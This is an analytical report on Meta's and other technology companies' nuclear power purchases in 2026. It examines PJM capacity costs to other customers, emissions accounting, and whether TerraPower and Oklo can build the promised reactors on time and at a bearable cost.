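Google made its largest nuclear purchase on 6 October 2026, agreeing to buy 890 MW for 20 years from uprates at 11 Constellation reactors in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM* (Walton, 2026) puts the combined expansion from Google's and Amazon's deals with Constellation, all agreed within a week, at almost 1.1 GW. Google is also supporting about 96 MW of uprates in Georgia and the restart of Duane Arnold, a plant of just over 600 MW in Iowa. Its agreement with the reactor developer Kairos Power aims for 500 MW of new reactors by 2035.

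| Company | Nuclear power under purchase contracts | Of which new or restarted | Further new reactors it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 3,730 MW, including Clinton | 463 MW | Up to 3,960 MW by 2035 |
| Amazon | At least 3,310 MW | At least 190 MW | More than 5,000 MW by 2039 (a goal) |
| Google | About 1,600 MW, perhaps 4,300 MW | About 1,600 MW | 500 MW by 2035 |
| Microsoft | 835 MW | 835 MW | |

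Google's nuclear total is uncertain. It also agreed to buy 2,700 MW for 15 years from Constellation's existing plants in PJM, but *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (World Nuclear News, 2026) does not specify which plants, and Constellation owns gas plants as well as reactors. Google has overtaken Meta only if at least about four-fifths of that power is nuclear.

Amazon could also be ahead. Its Calvert Cliffs agreement is meant to extend the plant's life as well as expand it, so the agreement may cover some of the existing output. Another 420 MW or so would be enough to pass Meta.

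Meta's claim to be "one of the most significant" buyers is fair. In January its purchase contracts were probably the largest of any technology company's, at 3,730 MW compared with Amazon's 3,120 MW. By October it was no longer clear that they were the largest.

Meta looks weaker when the comparison counts only contracted power that is new to the grid. Its only new capacity under contract is the Vistra uprates and 30 MW at Clinton, or 12% of what it has agreed to buy. Google has more than three times as much new capacity under contract, and Microsoft's single restart would add nearly twice as much as Meta's contracts. Those projects also have risks, since Constellation still has to do most of the work on Google's uprates and a restarted reactor can run late.

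The nuclear uprates in the Google deal are more than twice as large as Vistra's 433 MW, which both Meta and Vistra said in January would be the largest any corporate customer had supported in the United States. Google's should also arrive sooner. The first is due by 2028, three years before Perry's, and all of them are due before the end of 2032, two years before Vistra expects to finish.

None of Meta's 433 MW will count toward the federal target of 5 GW from uprates and restarts by 2030, because the first of it is due in 2031. Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's global head of energy and power, estimated in *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants* (2026) that Google's agreements would provide nearly a quarter of the target.

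Meta's case is stronger on new reactor designs. Its deals could lead to almost eight times as much new-reactor capacity by 2035 as Google's agreement with Kairos. Amazon's goal with X-energy is larger still, but is set for 2039. These figures are ambitions rather than purchases, so they are a better guide to how many projects each company is willing to encourage than to how much electricity it will receive.

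### What Meta has bought since January

Meta does not appear to have signed another nuclear purchase between January and 5 December 2026. Most of its new power contracts reported in those months were for solar farms in Texas:

- **Palmera, 180 MW**, in Freestone County, from the developer Zelestra, as Mishra (2026), in *Zelestra, Meta sign PPA for 180MWdc Palmera Solar Plant*, reported in June. This figure is the direct-current rating of the panels. The power that reaches the grid is usually about a quarter lower.
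- **Rabbit's Foot, 298 MW**, in North Texas, from the German energy company RWE, also in June, according to Proctor (2026), in *Meta Announces PPA With RWE for 298-MW Texas Solar Power Project*.
- **A 144 MW project** from Apex Clean Energy, in September. Meta will receive "exclusive rights to all environmental attributes" of its energy, DiGangi (2026), in *Meta, Apex Clean Energy agree to 144-MW Texas solar PPA*, reported. This lets Meta count the energy as clean in its accounts.

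The three solar farms would make about 1.2 TWh a year at 23.2%, the average American capacity factor for large solar plants. That is roughly a third of what the Vistra uprates should add and about 7% of what Perry and Davis-Besse make now. But all of it would come from new plants, and a solar farm usually takes much less time to build than a reactor. None of the three supplies PJM, the grid that serves Prometheus.

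Meta has also arranged power for particular data centers. In July the Canadian company Capital Power, which generates most of its electricity from gas, agreed to supply 250 MW to a new Meta data center in Sturgeon County, Alberta, according to *Meta and Capital Power seal 250MW energy supply agreement* (Pattanaik, 2026).

Gas is also important to Meta's plans in Texas. According to *Meta Announces Large Solar Purchase Agreement in Texas* (Nutall, 2026), the company's data center in El Paso is due to get a gas plant more than twice as large as the solar project in the agreement. The difference in energy produced would be even larger if the gas plant ran most of the time.

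## What do the deals do to other customers' bills and to emissions?

In January Meta said that it pays the full cost of the energy its data centers use, "so consumers don't bear these expenses", and that consumers will benefit from the extra supply from the Vistra uprates. The claim about costs may well be true of Meta's own electricity bill, but it leaves out the higher prices that other customers pay when a very large user joins the same market. The uprates will not lower those prices before 2031.

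### How one customer's demand raises another's bill

In PJM's energy market, every plant that runs in a given hour earns roughly the price of the most expensive plant needed. Suppose the cheaper plants can supply 100 MWh at $30 per MWh, and the next plant charges $50. Customers who use 100 MWh pay $3,000. If a data center adds 1 MWh of demand, PJM has to call on the next plant, and the price rises to $50 for everyone. The data center pays $50 for its own electricity, but the other customers now pay $5,000 for the same 100 MWh. Real offers rise in much smaller steps, so one data center raises the price by less than in this example.

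PJM's average energy price rose 50% in 2025, to $50.73 per MWh, mainly because of fuel and similar costs rather than data centers. Those costs accounted for nearly three-fifths of the increase, according to the *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that watches PJM's markets for abuse and bad design.

It blames data centers much more directly for the cost of capacity. Before each capacity auction, PJM forecasts peak demand for a future year and adds a reserve. It then pays one price for all the capacity it buys, so a planned data center can raise the price before it has used any electricity. In the July 2026 auction, PJM (2026) bought 138,318 MW for the year starting in June 2028, at $325 per MW per day:

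138,318 MW × $325 × 365 days ≈ $16.4 billion.

At this price, a data center that needs 1,000 MW of capacity pays about $119 million a year for it. If its added demand raised the price by $10 per MW-day, the total auction bill would rise by about $505 million.

The table combines results from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) with the monitor's estimates of how much existing and forecast data centers added. The $9.3 billion for 2025/26 is the monitor's total minus its figures for the later years.

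| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Total | Part due to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | No estimate |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion |

Utility Dive reported that data centers accounted for $29.4 billion, or 46% of the total, over the last four auctions. These estimates cover every data center in PJM's forecasts, not just Meta's.

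Data centers made an already tight market much tighter, but they were not the only cause of higher costs. By the monitor's figures, the latest auction would have cost about $10 billion even without them, more than four times the 2024/25 total. Old plants have closed, and since the 2025/26 auction PJM has used a new method to estimate how much capacity each plant can reliably provide when the grid is under most strain.

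About $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion in costs that the monitor attributed to data centers in the December 2025 auction was for unfinished data centers, according to Utility Dive. If developers cancel some of them, customers will have paid for capacity they did not need.

The price would be higher without a cap, which PJM agreed on with state governors after Pennsylvania's Josh Shapiro challenged its rising prices. Techstrong.it reported that the July auction would otherwise have reached $554.72. While the price is at the cap, another data center cannot raise it but does worsen the shortage. PJM was 6,831 MW short of what its reliability standard requires, with a reserve of 14.7% instead of 20%. The grid will therefore have less spare capacity, though blackouts are not certain. The cap was for four auctions, and July's was the third.

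In the first seven months of 2026, data centers added $10.48 per MWh to wholesale costs through the capacity market alone, or 9% of the total, according to Utility Dive (2026). At that rate, a home that uses 10 MWh a year would pay about $105 extra annually if its supplier passed on the average cost.

Meta's 20-year contracts partly protect it from rises in capacity prices that its own data centers help to cause. PJM notes that customers with long-term contracts are not exposed to the auction price for the capacity those contracts cover, and Meta is buying the capacity of Perry and Davis-Besse as well as their energy. Most households have no similar protection, and their suppliers can no longer get such a contract from these two plants.

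Meta's data centers raise prices, but Meta would presumably have built them without the Vistra contract. The contract does not by itself raise prices, because the two plants still count toward PJM's supply.

Power lines are a separate cost. All consumers have historically shared the cost of new lines for data centers, according to *Quick Facts* (2026) from the Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's advocate for residential customers. AEP Ohio's parent company has raised its investment plan by 30% to spend more on generation and transmission (Howland, 2026, *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*). The parent company's contracts with large users now total 84 GW, and Prometheus would account for little more than 1% of that.

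### What Ohio makes data centers pay

In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) ordered the utility AEP Ohio to create a special tariff for data centers. AEP Ohio had stopped connecting new data centers because it would have to build so many lines for them. The commission wanted to protect other customers from paying for lines that data centers asked for and then barely used (PUCO, 2025).

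The tariff requires large new data centers to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years. A data center that reserves 500 MW and uses 300 MW still pays for 425 MW. According to the law firm Vorys, the minimum used to be 65%, and the tariff also applies when an existing data center expands by more than 25 MW. Some older contracts are exempt, so the tariff may not cover all of Meta's New Albany campus, but Meta's temporary supply from the substation built for Intel does have an 85% minimum.

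Meta had supported a weaker version through its affiliate Sidecat, which signed a rival settlement with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. The Consumers' Counsel said this proposal would have shifted more costs onto households. The Counsel was not neutral, because it had signed the winning settlement, but Meta's choice fits poorly with its claim to spare consumers these costs.

The tariff seems to have discouraged speculative projects. AEP Ohio had received requests for 30,000 MW, but developers signed for only 5,642 MW once they had to commit money, WOWO reported. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association argues that the 30,000 MW was never realistic. By February 2026 manufacturers and other heavy users were challenging the tariff in the Ohio Supreme Court on the grounds that it singles out one industry, according to *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (The Marietta Times, 2026).

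PUCO has since added two more protections. In April 2026 it approved a minimum monthly charge for new data center customers (WYSU, *State utilities commission approves AEP Ohio rate changes*, 2026). In August it changed the rules for default service, the electricity that AEP Ohio buys for customers who have not chosen a supplier. A data center that wants to return to default service must now give 180 days' notice, and AEP Ohio will buy its power separately and charge it the whole cost (PUCO, 2026). Without this rule, one very large customer could raise the price for every household on the default rate.

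Five data center owners are also contributing $18 million to a fund that helps AEP Ohio customers with their bills (Donaldson, 2026, *Data centers donate to AEP Ohio bills fund*). That is about 0.3% of the $6.3 billion the monitor attributes to data centers in a single PJM auction.

Ohio's rules deal mainly with wires and default service. They cannot stop a data center from raising the regional price of capacity, because PJM sets that price under federal rules.

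### Who pays for new supply in PJM

On 4 March 2026, Meta, Google, Microsoft and other companies signed a pledge at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centers. Utility Dive reported that Joseph Bowring, president of Monitoring Analytics, said the pledge was impossible to keep in PJM under the current rules.

Bowring wants data centers to bring their own new generation. Those that can't would buy capacity in a separate auction, under 15-year contracts with new plants only. Other customers then wouldn't have to compete with data centers for capacity or pay if one closed early. Until there was enough supply, data centers without their own generation would have to wait for a connection or accept being the first to lose power in a shortage.

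Under this plan, the uprates and the new reactors, if built, would count as new generation, but Meta's purchase of existing nuclear output would not. The on-site gas plants at New Albany supply buildings that take no power from PJM, so today they do more than the Vistra contracts to protect other customers' capacity bills.

PJM instead chose a one-time "backstop" purchase of new capacity to cover its shortage. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity markets, accepted most of the plan on 29 September but suspended it for five months. The commission's main concern was how PJM would divide the costs, according to *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026).

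PJM filed a new version a month later. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) gives a start date of 1 March 2027, with results on 10 May. PJM would sign contracts for up to 15 years at an average of no more than $555 per MW-day. If it bought 6,800 MW at that price, the cost would be

6,800 MW × $555 × 365 days ≈ $1.4 billion a year.

PJM's plan would bill electricity suppliers, not the data centers themselves, and divide the cost according to how fast large users are growing in each area. PJM said in its original filing that the plan would work only if states protected their retail customers from cost shifts (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). Bowring's plan tries to avoid this weakness by binding each data center to a generator by contract.

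The purchase may end up much smaller. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that utilities have lowered their forecasts for large users, and that analysts at Jefferies think PJM might need as little as 630 MW. That would be good for reliability, but it would also mean that the July auction, whose price other customers will still have to pay, relied on forecast demand that mostly won't materialize.

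But in October FERC rejected most of a second PJM proposal, which would have let PJM cut power to large users that had not arranged matching new generation. FERC rejected it because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026). The same month, the Department of Energy urged PJM to make large new users pay for the generation and infrastructure that serve them (*Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers*, 2026).

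In November the market monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to delay its next capacity auction, planned for December 2026, until it had taken data centers out of the forecast. They feared billions of dollars in unnecessary costs (Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*).

### Do the Vistra contracts add anything?

Perry and Davis-Besse will supply PJM with the same amount of power as before, but the grid will also have to serve Meta's data centers. Critics conclude that buying the output of old plants lacks additionality, because it adds demand without adding supply, and another plant has to run more to make up the difference. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association has a related complaint about PJM's auctions, which it says leave customers "overpaying the same legacy plants" instead of paying for new ones, Utility Dive reported.

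Defenders of the deals reply that the uprates are new supply, that long contracts make license renewals more likely, and that these plants nearly closed a few years ago.

**The uprates are the best of these arguments.** PJM badly needs new capacity, but its July auction brought in only 525 MW, including 208 MW from uprates at plants of every kind. Vistra's 433 MW is about twice that uprate total, but only about 6% of PJM's shortage and less than Prometheus alone will need. Some of Vistra's uprates might have happened without Meta, because Google and Amazon were also signing contracts for uprates and the DOE has since offered Vistra a loan. Still, the uprates needed a customer to commit to buying the power, and Meta made that commitment.

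License renewals matter only later, because all four reactors can already run until at least 2036.

The plants' brush with closure is weaker evidence, since the market has changed so much. At $325 per MW-day, the capacity of Perry and Davis-Besse is worth about

2,176 MW × ($325 − $29) × 365 days ≈ $235 million

a year more than at the 2024/25 price, before PJM's deduction for expected outages. Monitoring Analytics also calculated that a new nuclear plant would have earned 47% more from the energy market in 2025, after its running costs, than in 2024. Customers across PJM were already paying enough to keep old reactors open, partly because of data centers.

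The two plants make five times as much electricity as the uprates will add, so if Meta's contract lowered their chance of closing by 20 percentage points, it would save as much clean energy on average as the uprates create. An effect that large is hard to believe for 2028, when prices are high and the licenses have years to run, but easier to believe for 2040.

The Treasury's January 2025 rules for the clean hydrogen tax credit offer one possible way to decide how much electricity from an old reactor counts as new. They count uprates, plus up to 200 MW from each existing reactor that meets tests of financial weakness. If Perry and Davis-Besse both passed, 833 MW of Meta's 2,609 MW would count, or 32%. The rules do not apply to data centers, and the 200 MW limit is more a political compromise than a measurement. Still, counting about a third of the power seems fairer to Meta than counting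 only the uprates, and fairer to everyone else than counting all of it.

### What fills the gap

The uprates can be compared directly with the demand from one large cluster. At a capacity factor of 92%, they would make

433 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.92 ≈ 3.5 million MWh,

or 3.5 TWh a year. A 1 GW cluster with an average load of 80%, the top of Epoch AI's range, would use

1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.80 ≈ 7.0 million MWh,

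or 7.0 TWh. Other plants have to supply the remaining 3.5 TWh each year. Until the first uprate is ready in 2031, they have to supply all 7.0 TWh.

At Prometheus, on-site gas plants will fill much of the gap. Buildings on the public grid will rely on plants that can increase their output. Reactors already run at full power whenever they can, and wind and solar output depends on the weather, so extra demand falls mostly on gas and coal, which provide 46% and 18% of the capacity PJM has secured for 2028/29.

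Coal plants met much of the increase in PJM's electricity demand in 2025. Average demand rose by 3.7%. Output from coal plants rose by 19%, while output from gas plants fell slightly, according to Monitoring Analytics. Solar output grew by 41%, but from a small base. Fuel prices affect this mix each year, so coal will not always meet so much of the increase.

An efficient gas plant emits about 0.4 metric tons of carbon dioxide per MWh, and a coal plant about 1 metric ton. Filling a 3.5 TWh gap would add about 1.4 million metric tons of emissions a year if all the power came from gas, and 3.5 million if it all came from coal. Both figures are twice as high before the uprates.

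New reactors could close the gap in the 2030s. Oklo's first two would cover about a third of it, and its full campus would supply well over twice the missing amount. The additional data centers Meta plans would widen the gap again.

### How Meta can report clean power while gas plants run

Most large companies calculate their emissions under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of voluntary standards from two nonprofits, the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. Its current rules for purchased electricity date from 2015 and require two figures. The location-based figure uses the average emissions of the local grid, regardless of the company's contracts. For the market-based figure, which companies usually advertise, a company can subtract clean electricity it has bought, provided that nobody else claims it.

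For example, on an imaginary grid, reactors and gas plants each make 10 TWh a year, and emissions are 4 million metric tons. A new data center uses 5 TWh a year. The reactors can't make more, so the gas plants do, and emissions rise to 6 million tons. The data center then contracts for 5 TWh of the nuclear output and reports zero emissions from its electricity.

The other customers still use 20 TWh, but only 5 TWh of nuclear power is left for them in the accounts, so their share of emissions rises from 4 million to 6 million metric tons. If they use the grid's average emissions rate instead, they report 4.8 million metric tons, and nobody reports the remaining 1.2 million.

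Everyone in this example followed the rules. Meta can likewise report very low market-based emissions in Ohio, even though the gas plants that supply the tents could emit more than a million metric tons a year. The location-based figure better reflects the emissions caused by the data centers' demand, but it uses an average for the whole grid, so it may also miss emissions from a private gas plant.

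Yearly matching makes this easier because it compares only totals. Hourly matching requires the clean plant to generate in the same hour as the company consumes. In October 2025 the Greenhouse Gas Protocol published a draft revision that would require large companies to match hourly, using power from a grid region that could deliver it to them. It planned to finish the standard in 2027 and asked whether contracts already signed should be exempt. Yearly matching remains acceptable until a new standard takes effect.

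The draft would stop Meta from counting Texas solar power toward its data centers in Ohio. The Vistra contracts would fit its rules very well, because Perry's 1,268 MW is enough for a 1 GW cluster in any hour when the plant is running, and from December 2027 Davis-Besse could cover most of the demand while Perry refuels. A strict delivery rule might still exclude the gas-powered tents.

Hourly matching therefore corrects the timing of Meta's claims but doesn't show whether its purchases add clean power. In the imaginary grid above, the reactors run every hour, so the data center would pass an hourly test even though emissions would rise by 2 million metric tons.

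Meta and Amazon belong to the Emissions First Partnership, which wants companies to account for clean power purchases by how much they reduce emissions, instead of by whether the power is generated in the same hours the buyer uses electricity. Under this approach, a solar farm that displaces coal in one state could count for more than one that displaces gas in another. If only reductions caused by the buyer counted, Meta would get full credit for the uprates if they depended on its contract, and much less for the existing output of Perry and Davis-Besse.

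## Can the new reactors be built on time and at a bearable cost?

New reactors would add clean power under any accounting method, provided TerraPower and Oklo can build them. Neither company has run a commercial power reactor. They have announced up to 24 reactors for Meta (eight Natrium units from TerraPower and 16 Auroras from Oklo), with a combined capacity of 3,960 MW. The first should start in 2030 and the last by the end of 2035.

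### Twenty-four reactors in six years

The schedule averages four reactors a year. France, in one of the fastest nuclear programs in history, connected 54 reactors to its grid between 1977 and 1993, a little over three a year. One state-owned utility bought them from one manufacturer, which started from an American design that was already running.

Measured by capacity, the pace looks much easier because Meta's reactors would be small, adding 660 MW a year. *Nuclear* (2025), a cost baseline from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a federal research center, reports that the United States has historically added an average of 4.5 GW a year, with peaks above 10 GW in the 1970s. But a whole industry with dozens of customers achieved those rates, and it has since shrunk. The laboratory's three scenarios for all new reactors in the United States and Canada by 2035 are 1, 3 and 14 GW. Meta's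 projects alone would exceed the middle scenario, although the laboratory has not yet adjusted its scenarios for the new demand from data centers.

NLR also estimates that a small reactor takes 43 months from the start of site work to commercial operation if all goes well, 55 in the middle case and 71 in the slow one. Counting back from the companies' dates gives the latest month they could start.

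| Reactors | Target | Latest start, 43 months | Latest start, 55 months | Latest start, 71 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oklo's first two | End of 2030 | May 2027 | May 2026 | January 2025 |
| TerraPower's first two | End of 2032 | May 2029 | May 2028 | January 2027 |
| Oklo's last | End of 2034 | May 2031 | May 2030 | January 2029 |
| TerraPower's last | End of 2035 | May 2032 | May 2031 | January 2030 |

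These durations are for reactors of about 300 MW, so a 75 MW Aurora may take less time. Oklo is allowing about three years for its first one in Idaho. Even at that speed, Oklo would have to start in Ohio by the end of 2027, and it has not announced a license application. In the middle case, TerraPower has less than 18 months to choose a site for Meta's first pair, study it and get a permit.

Builders have occasionally been this fast with a new design. In the 1990s Japan finished two reactors of a new type at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in about four years each, but the companies had already built many similar plants. The record for large sodium-cooled reactors is worse. Russia needed about ten years to complete its BN-800 after resuming work in 2006. India began building one in 2004 and planned to finish it in 2010, but the reactor had still not started up at the end of 2024.

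Completing Meta's first two Natrium units in 2034 or 2035 would therefore be a good result. TerraPower seems very unlikely to complete all eight by 2035.

### What happened at Vogtle and in Idaho

The last two reactors completed in the United States, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, were also the first American units of a new design. They were supposed to cost $14 billion and start in 2016 and 2017. They entered service in July 2023 and April 2024 and cost more than $30 billion. David Williams, who trained as a nuclear engineer and works for Utah's Division of Public Utilities, raised this history in *Direct Testimony of David Williams* (2026), when state regulators were considering a contract for power from TerraPower's first plant. He pointed out that Vogtle's reactors were only a new kind of water-cooled reactor, while TerraPower's Natrium is a completely different type.

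The blog Live in the Future puts Vogtle's final cost at $36 billion, or about $16,100 per kilowatt. The owners of V.C. Summer in South Carolina abandoned two unfinished reactors of the same design in 2017, after spending about $9 billion.

Small reactors are supposed to avoid this because factories can make more of the parts and each unit puts less money at risk. NuScale, an Oregon company, came closest to testing the idea. It planned to build six small water-cooled reactors in Idaho for a group of Utah's town-owned utilities. The target price rose from $58 per MWh in 2021 to $89 by January 2023, even after federal subsidies, as steel and borrowing became more expensive. The estimated construction cost rose from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion for 462 MW, or about $20,100 per kilowatt. The towns had signed up for only around a quarter of the power, and in November 2023 they and NuScale canceled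 the project.

These cases are typical of the industry. *An international comparative assessment of construction cost overruns for electricity infrastructure* (Sovacool, Gilbert and Nugent, 2014) compared 401 power projects around the world, including 180 reactors. The reactors cost 117% more than planned on average, and nearly all of them went over budget. The average overrun was about 8% for wind farms and 1% for solar plants. Most of the reactors were large, so small ones may do better, but NuScale's cost estimate rose by 75% before construction had begun.

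### What the new power might cost

The first Natrium plant, at Kemmerer, will cost $4 billion, according to Reuters' *US cost sharing thrusts next gen nuclear into construction phase* (2026). That is about $11,600 per kilowatt. Power Magazine traces the same figure to Levesque in 2021, before several years of high inflation and a delay of at least two years, so it is probably out of date. The Union of Concerned Scientists' figure of $10 billion would work out to $29,000 per kilowatt.

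BloombergNEF estimates that Oklo's campus and the first two Natrium units will cost more than $14 billion, according to Bloomberg Government. That works out to about $7,400 per kilowatt, less than half of what Vogtle cost per kilowatt. The estimate is the best public indication of what an Aurora will cost.

Analysts compare different kinds of plant by their levelized cost, which is roughly a plant's lifetime cost divided by the electricity it makes. Lazard's *LCOE+* (2026) is the best-known source of these estimates. The table gives its ranges for new plants without subsidies, as Utility Dive and TaiyangNews' *Lazard* reported them, along with TerraPower's forecast and the likely price of Vistra's uprates.

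| Type of power | Cost or price per MWh |
|---|---|
| New nuclear (Lazard) | $175 to $255 |
| Natrium in Britain (TerraPower) | Under $135 |
| Vistra's uprates (estimate from Vistra's forecasts) | $80 to $115 |
| Efficient gas plant (Lazard) | $51 to $129 |
| Solar with storage (Lazard) | From $61 |
| Solar alone (Lazard) | $40 to $98 |

PV Tech (2026) reported that BloombergNEF puts the cost of nuclear even higher, at $258 per MWh, compared with $102 for gas and $39 for solar. But both firms' nuclear figures are for conventional reactors. Lazard based the range in its 2025 edition on Vogtle's estimated costs, so it indicates what nuclear costs when a project goes badly. TerraPower's figure comes from the company selling the reactors. Levesque told Twidale (2026), in *Gates-backed TerraPower targets British nuclear power plant start by 2034*, that it was less than £100, and argued that this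 would compete with solar and batteries.

EIA's *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) warns that direct comparisons like these are misleading. A solar farm with a few hours of storage cannot run a data center through a cloudy week, but a reactor or a gas plant can, and the gas plant can be built much sooner. Gas is therefore nuclear's real competitor in Ohio. New nuclear power costs more than gas power unless gas is near the top of its cost range, so otherwise Meta would have to be willing to pay extra for low emissions.

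In June 2026, Utah's regulators approved a contract for the utility PacifiCorp to buy power from the Natrium plant at Kemmerer, but the price is secret. David Williams compared it with Lazard's range in his testimony, but the result is blacked out in the public version. He also found that PacifiCorp's planning model had selected the plant with its cost set to zero.

### How a delay raises the price

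A reactor earns nothing until it runs, but interest on the money already spent keeps growing. Suppose a 345 MW unit costs $2.5 billion before interest, close to BloombergNEF's average. The builder spends the money evenly over four years and pays 8% interest. The average dollar is then outstanding for two years, so on opening day the debt is about

$2.5 billion × 1.08² ≈ $2.92 billion.

Repaying that over 30 years takes about $259 million a year. The unit makes 2.75 million MWh a year, which gives

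$259 million ÷ 2.75 million MWh ≈ $94 per MWh.

Now suppose a faulty part stops the project for three years just before it opens, and that fixing the fault costs nothing. The debt grows to

$2.92 billion × 1.08³ ≈ $3.67 billion,

and the cost rises to about $119 per MWh. Three idle years have added $25 without buying any steel or concrete. In reality the builder would also have to keep paying staff and contractors.

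Fuel, staff and maintenance add roughly $25 to $30 per MWh at existing American reactors and would probably add more at a small one. Even the unit built on time would therefore need about $120 per MWh or more, which leaves little margin below Levesque's $135.

A cost overrun or a low capacity factor could do as much damage as a delay. The average cost overrun that Sovacool and colleagues found would raise the $94 to $204, and a capacity factor of 70% instead of 91% would raise it to about $122. David Williams thinks PacifiCorp should plan for something like the lower capacity factor, because the capacity factors of American reactors started low and improved as the technology matured.

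### The case for optimism

Despite this record, supporters of the new reactors have reason to expect costs to fall as companies repeat the same design. NLR assumes that the cost per kilowatt of small reactors falls by 9.5% each time the number of units doubles. If Kemmerer is the first unit and costs $4 billion, the ninth unit, which would be Meta's last, would cost about $8,400 per kilowatt, or about 27% less. The laboratory also suggests that putting eight units on one site saves another 30%. That would bring the cost below $6,000 per kilowatt, less than BloombergNEF's estimate.

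The evidence that reactors become less expensive as more are built is mixed. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that later American plants built to a standard design usually cost more than the first plant of that design. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that costs fell in South Korea, although critics objected that its figures leave out interest.

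*Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2015) may explain part of the difference. It found that experience lowered costs at French and American plants when the same engineering firm built the same model again. TerraPower has kept one model, which counts in its favor. But Bechtel has left Kemmerer, and Hyundai, the contractor for later units, has no role there so far. Oklo has changed the Aurora's size repeatedly.

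Meeting Meta's dates would also make it hard for the companies to get most of the savings from experience, even on units after the first pair. TerraPower plans to load fuel at Kemmerer in 2030 and begin commercial operation in 2031, according to Power Magazine. In the middle case in the table of start dates, it would have to start building even the last of Meta's eight units by May 2031.

Faster licensing shortens the wait before construction but saves little money. The NRC issued Kemmerer's construction permit two years after TerraPower applied, well ahead of its own schedule, and a second Natrium site should be quicker. But the time saved comes before construction, when the developer has borrowed relatively little, and licensing makes up only about 2.5% of a small reactor's capital cost in NLR's breakdown. Faster licensing also would not have prevented Vogtle's seven-year delay, which arose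 after the plant got its license in 2012.

Federal money could help more. At 5% interest instead of 8%, power from the unit in the example would cost $65 per MWh instead of $94, and the three-year delay would add only $10. A federal tax credit can also cover at least 30% of a reactor's cost if construction starts by the end of 2033. But cheap loans do not prevent overruns, and Vogtle went over budget despite $12 billion in federal loan guarantees. TerraPower and Oklo do not appear to have secured federal loans for Meta's reactors.

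The government is giving the Kemmerer project a grant of up to $2 billion, and TerraPower's chief operations officer suggested to Reuters that the private investment depended on it. Nobody has announced such a grant for the later units. Meta argues that its commitments give both developers the certainty they need to raise capital. There is some evidence of this for Oklo, since Meta's prepayment supports the fuel contracts Oklo signed in November. But Oklo's share price fell by almost three-quarters between January and November, so investors evidently did not regard Meta's support as enough.

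PacifiCorp, Kemmerer's first customer, has been much more cautious about the reactor than Meta was in its announcement, which is sensible for a utility. In 2021 it planned to own the plant, Power Magazine reported. Now it will only buy the electricity, so TerraPower will have to deal with any overrun. The Public Service Commission of Utah's *Order Approving the Settlement* (2026) records that the utility will keep its neighboring Naughton plant available so it does not have to rely on the reactor. According to David Williams, PacifiCorp told Utah officials that it could not know how the reactor would perform in 2032 "or if it will ever generate".

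### Will Meta keep paying?

Meta can afford these reactors. It plans up to $145 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). BloombergNEF's figure of $14 billion, spread over most of a decade, is less than a tenth of that. If TerraPower and Oklo built all 24 reactors and Meta bought all the power at $135 per MWh, Meta would pay about $4.3 billion a year.

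It is unclear whether Meta will still want to pay for the reactors. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reported that the building boom had pushed Meta into negative free cash flow. Investors then became less patient. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November, and chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November. This was partly because investors worried that AI spending might not pay off.

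Meta has not said it is reconsidering the nuclear deals, but if it had to cut spending, the reactors planned for the 2030s would be easy to drop. They will not power the data centers it is opening now, and it has announced no obligation to buy their electricity. Gas plants and chips already on order would be harder to cancel. American utilities faced a similar choice in the 1970s and 1980s and canceled more than 100 reactors as electricity demand grew more slowly than they had forecast and interest rates rose.

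Another buyer might take Meta's place, since Google and Amazon were still signing nuclear contracts in the autumn. That would protect TerraPower and Oklo if Meta alone ran into trouble. It would help much less in a general AI slump, when all the likely buyers would be cutting back.

A binding power purchase agreement for the first reactors, with a minimum payment, would remove much of this doubt. TerraPower will probably need one by about 2028 to borrow the money for Meta's first pair and start building on schedule.
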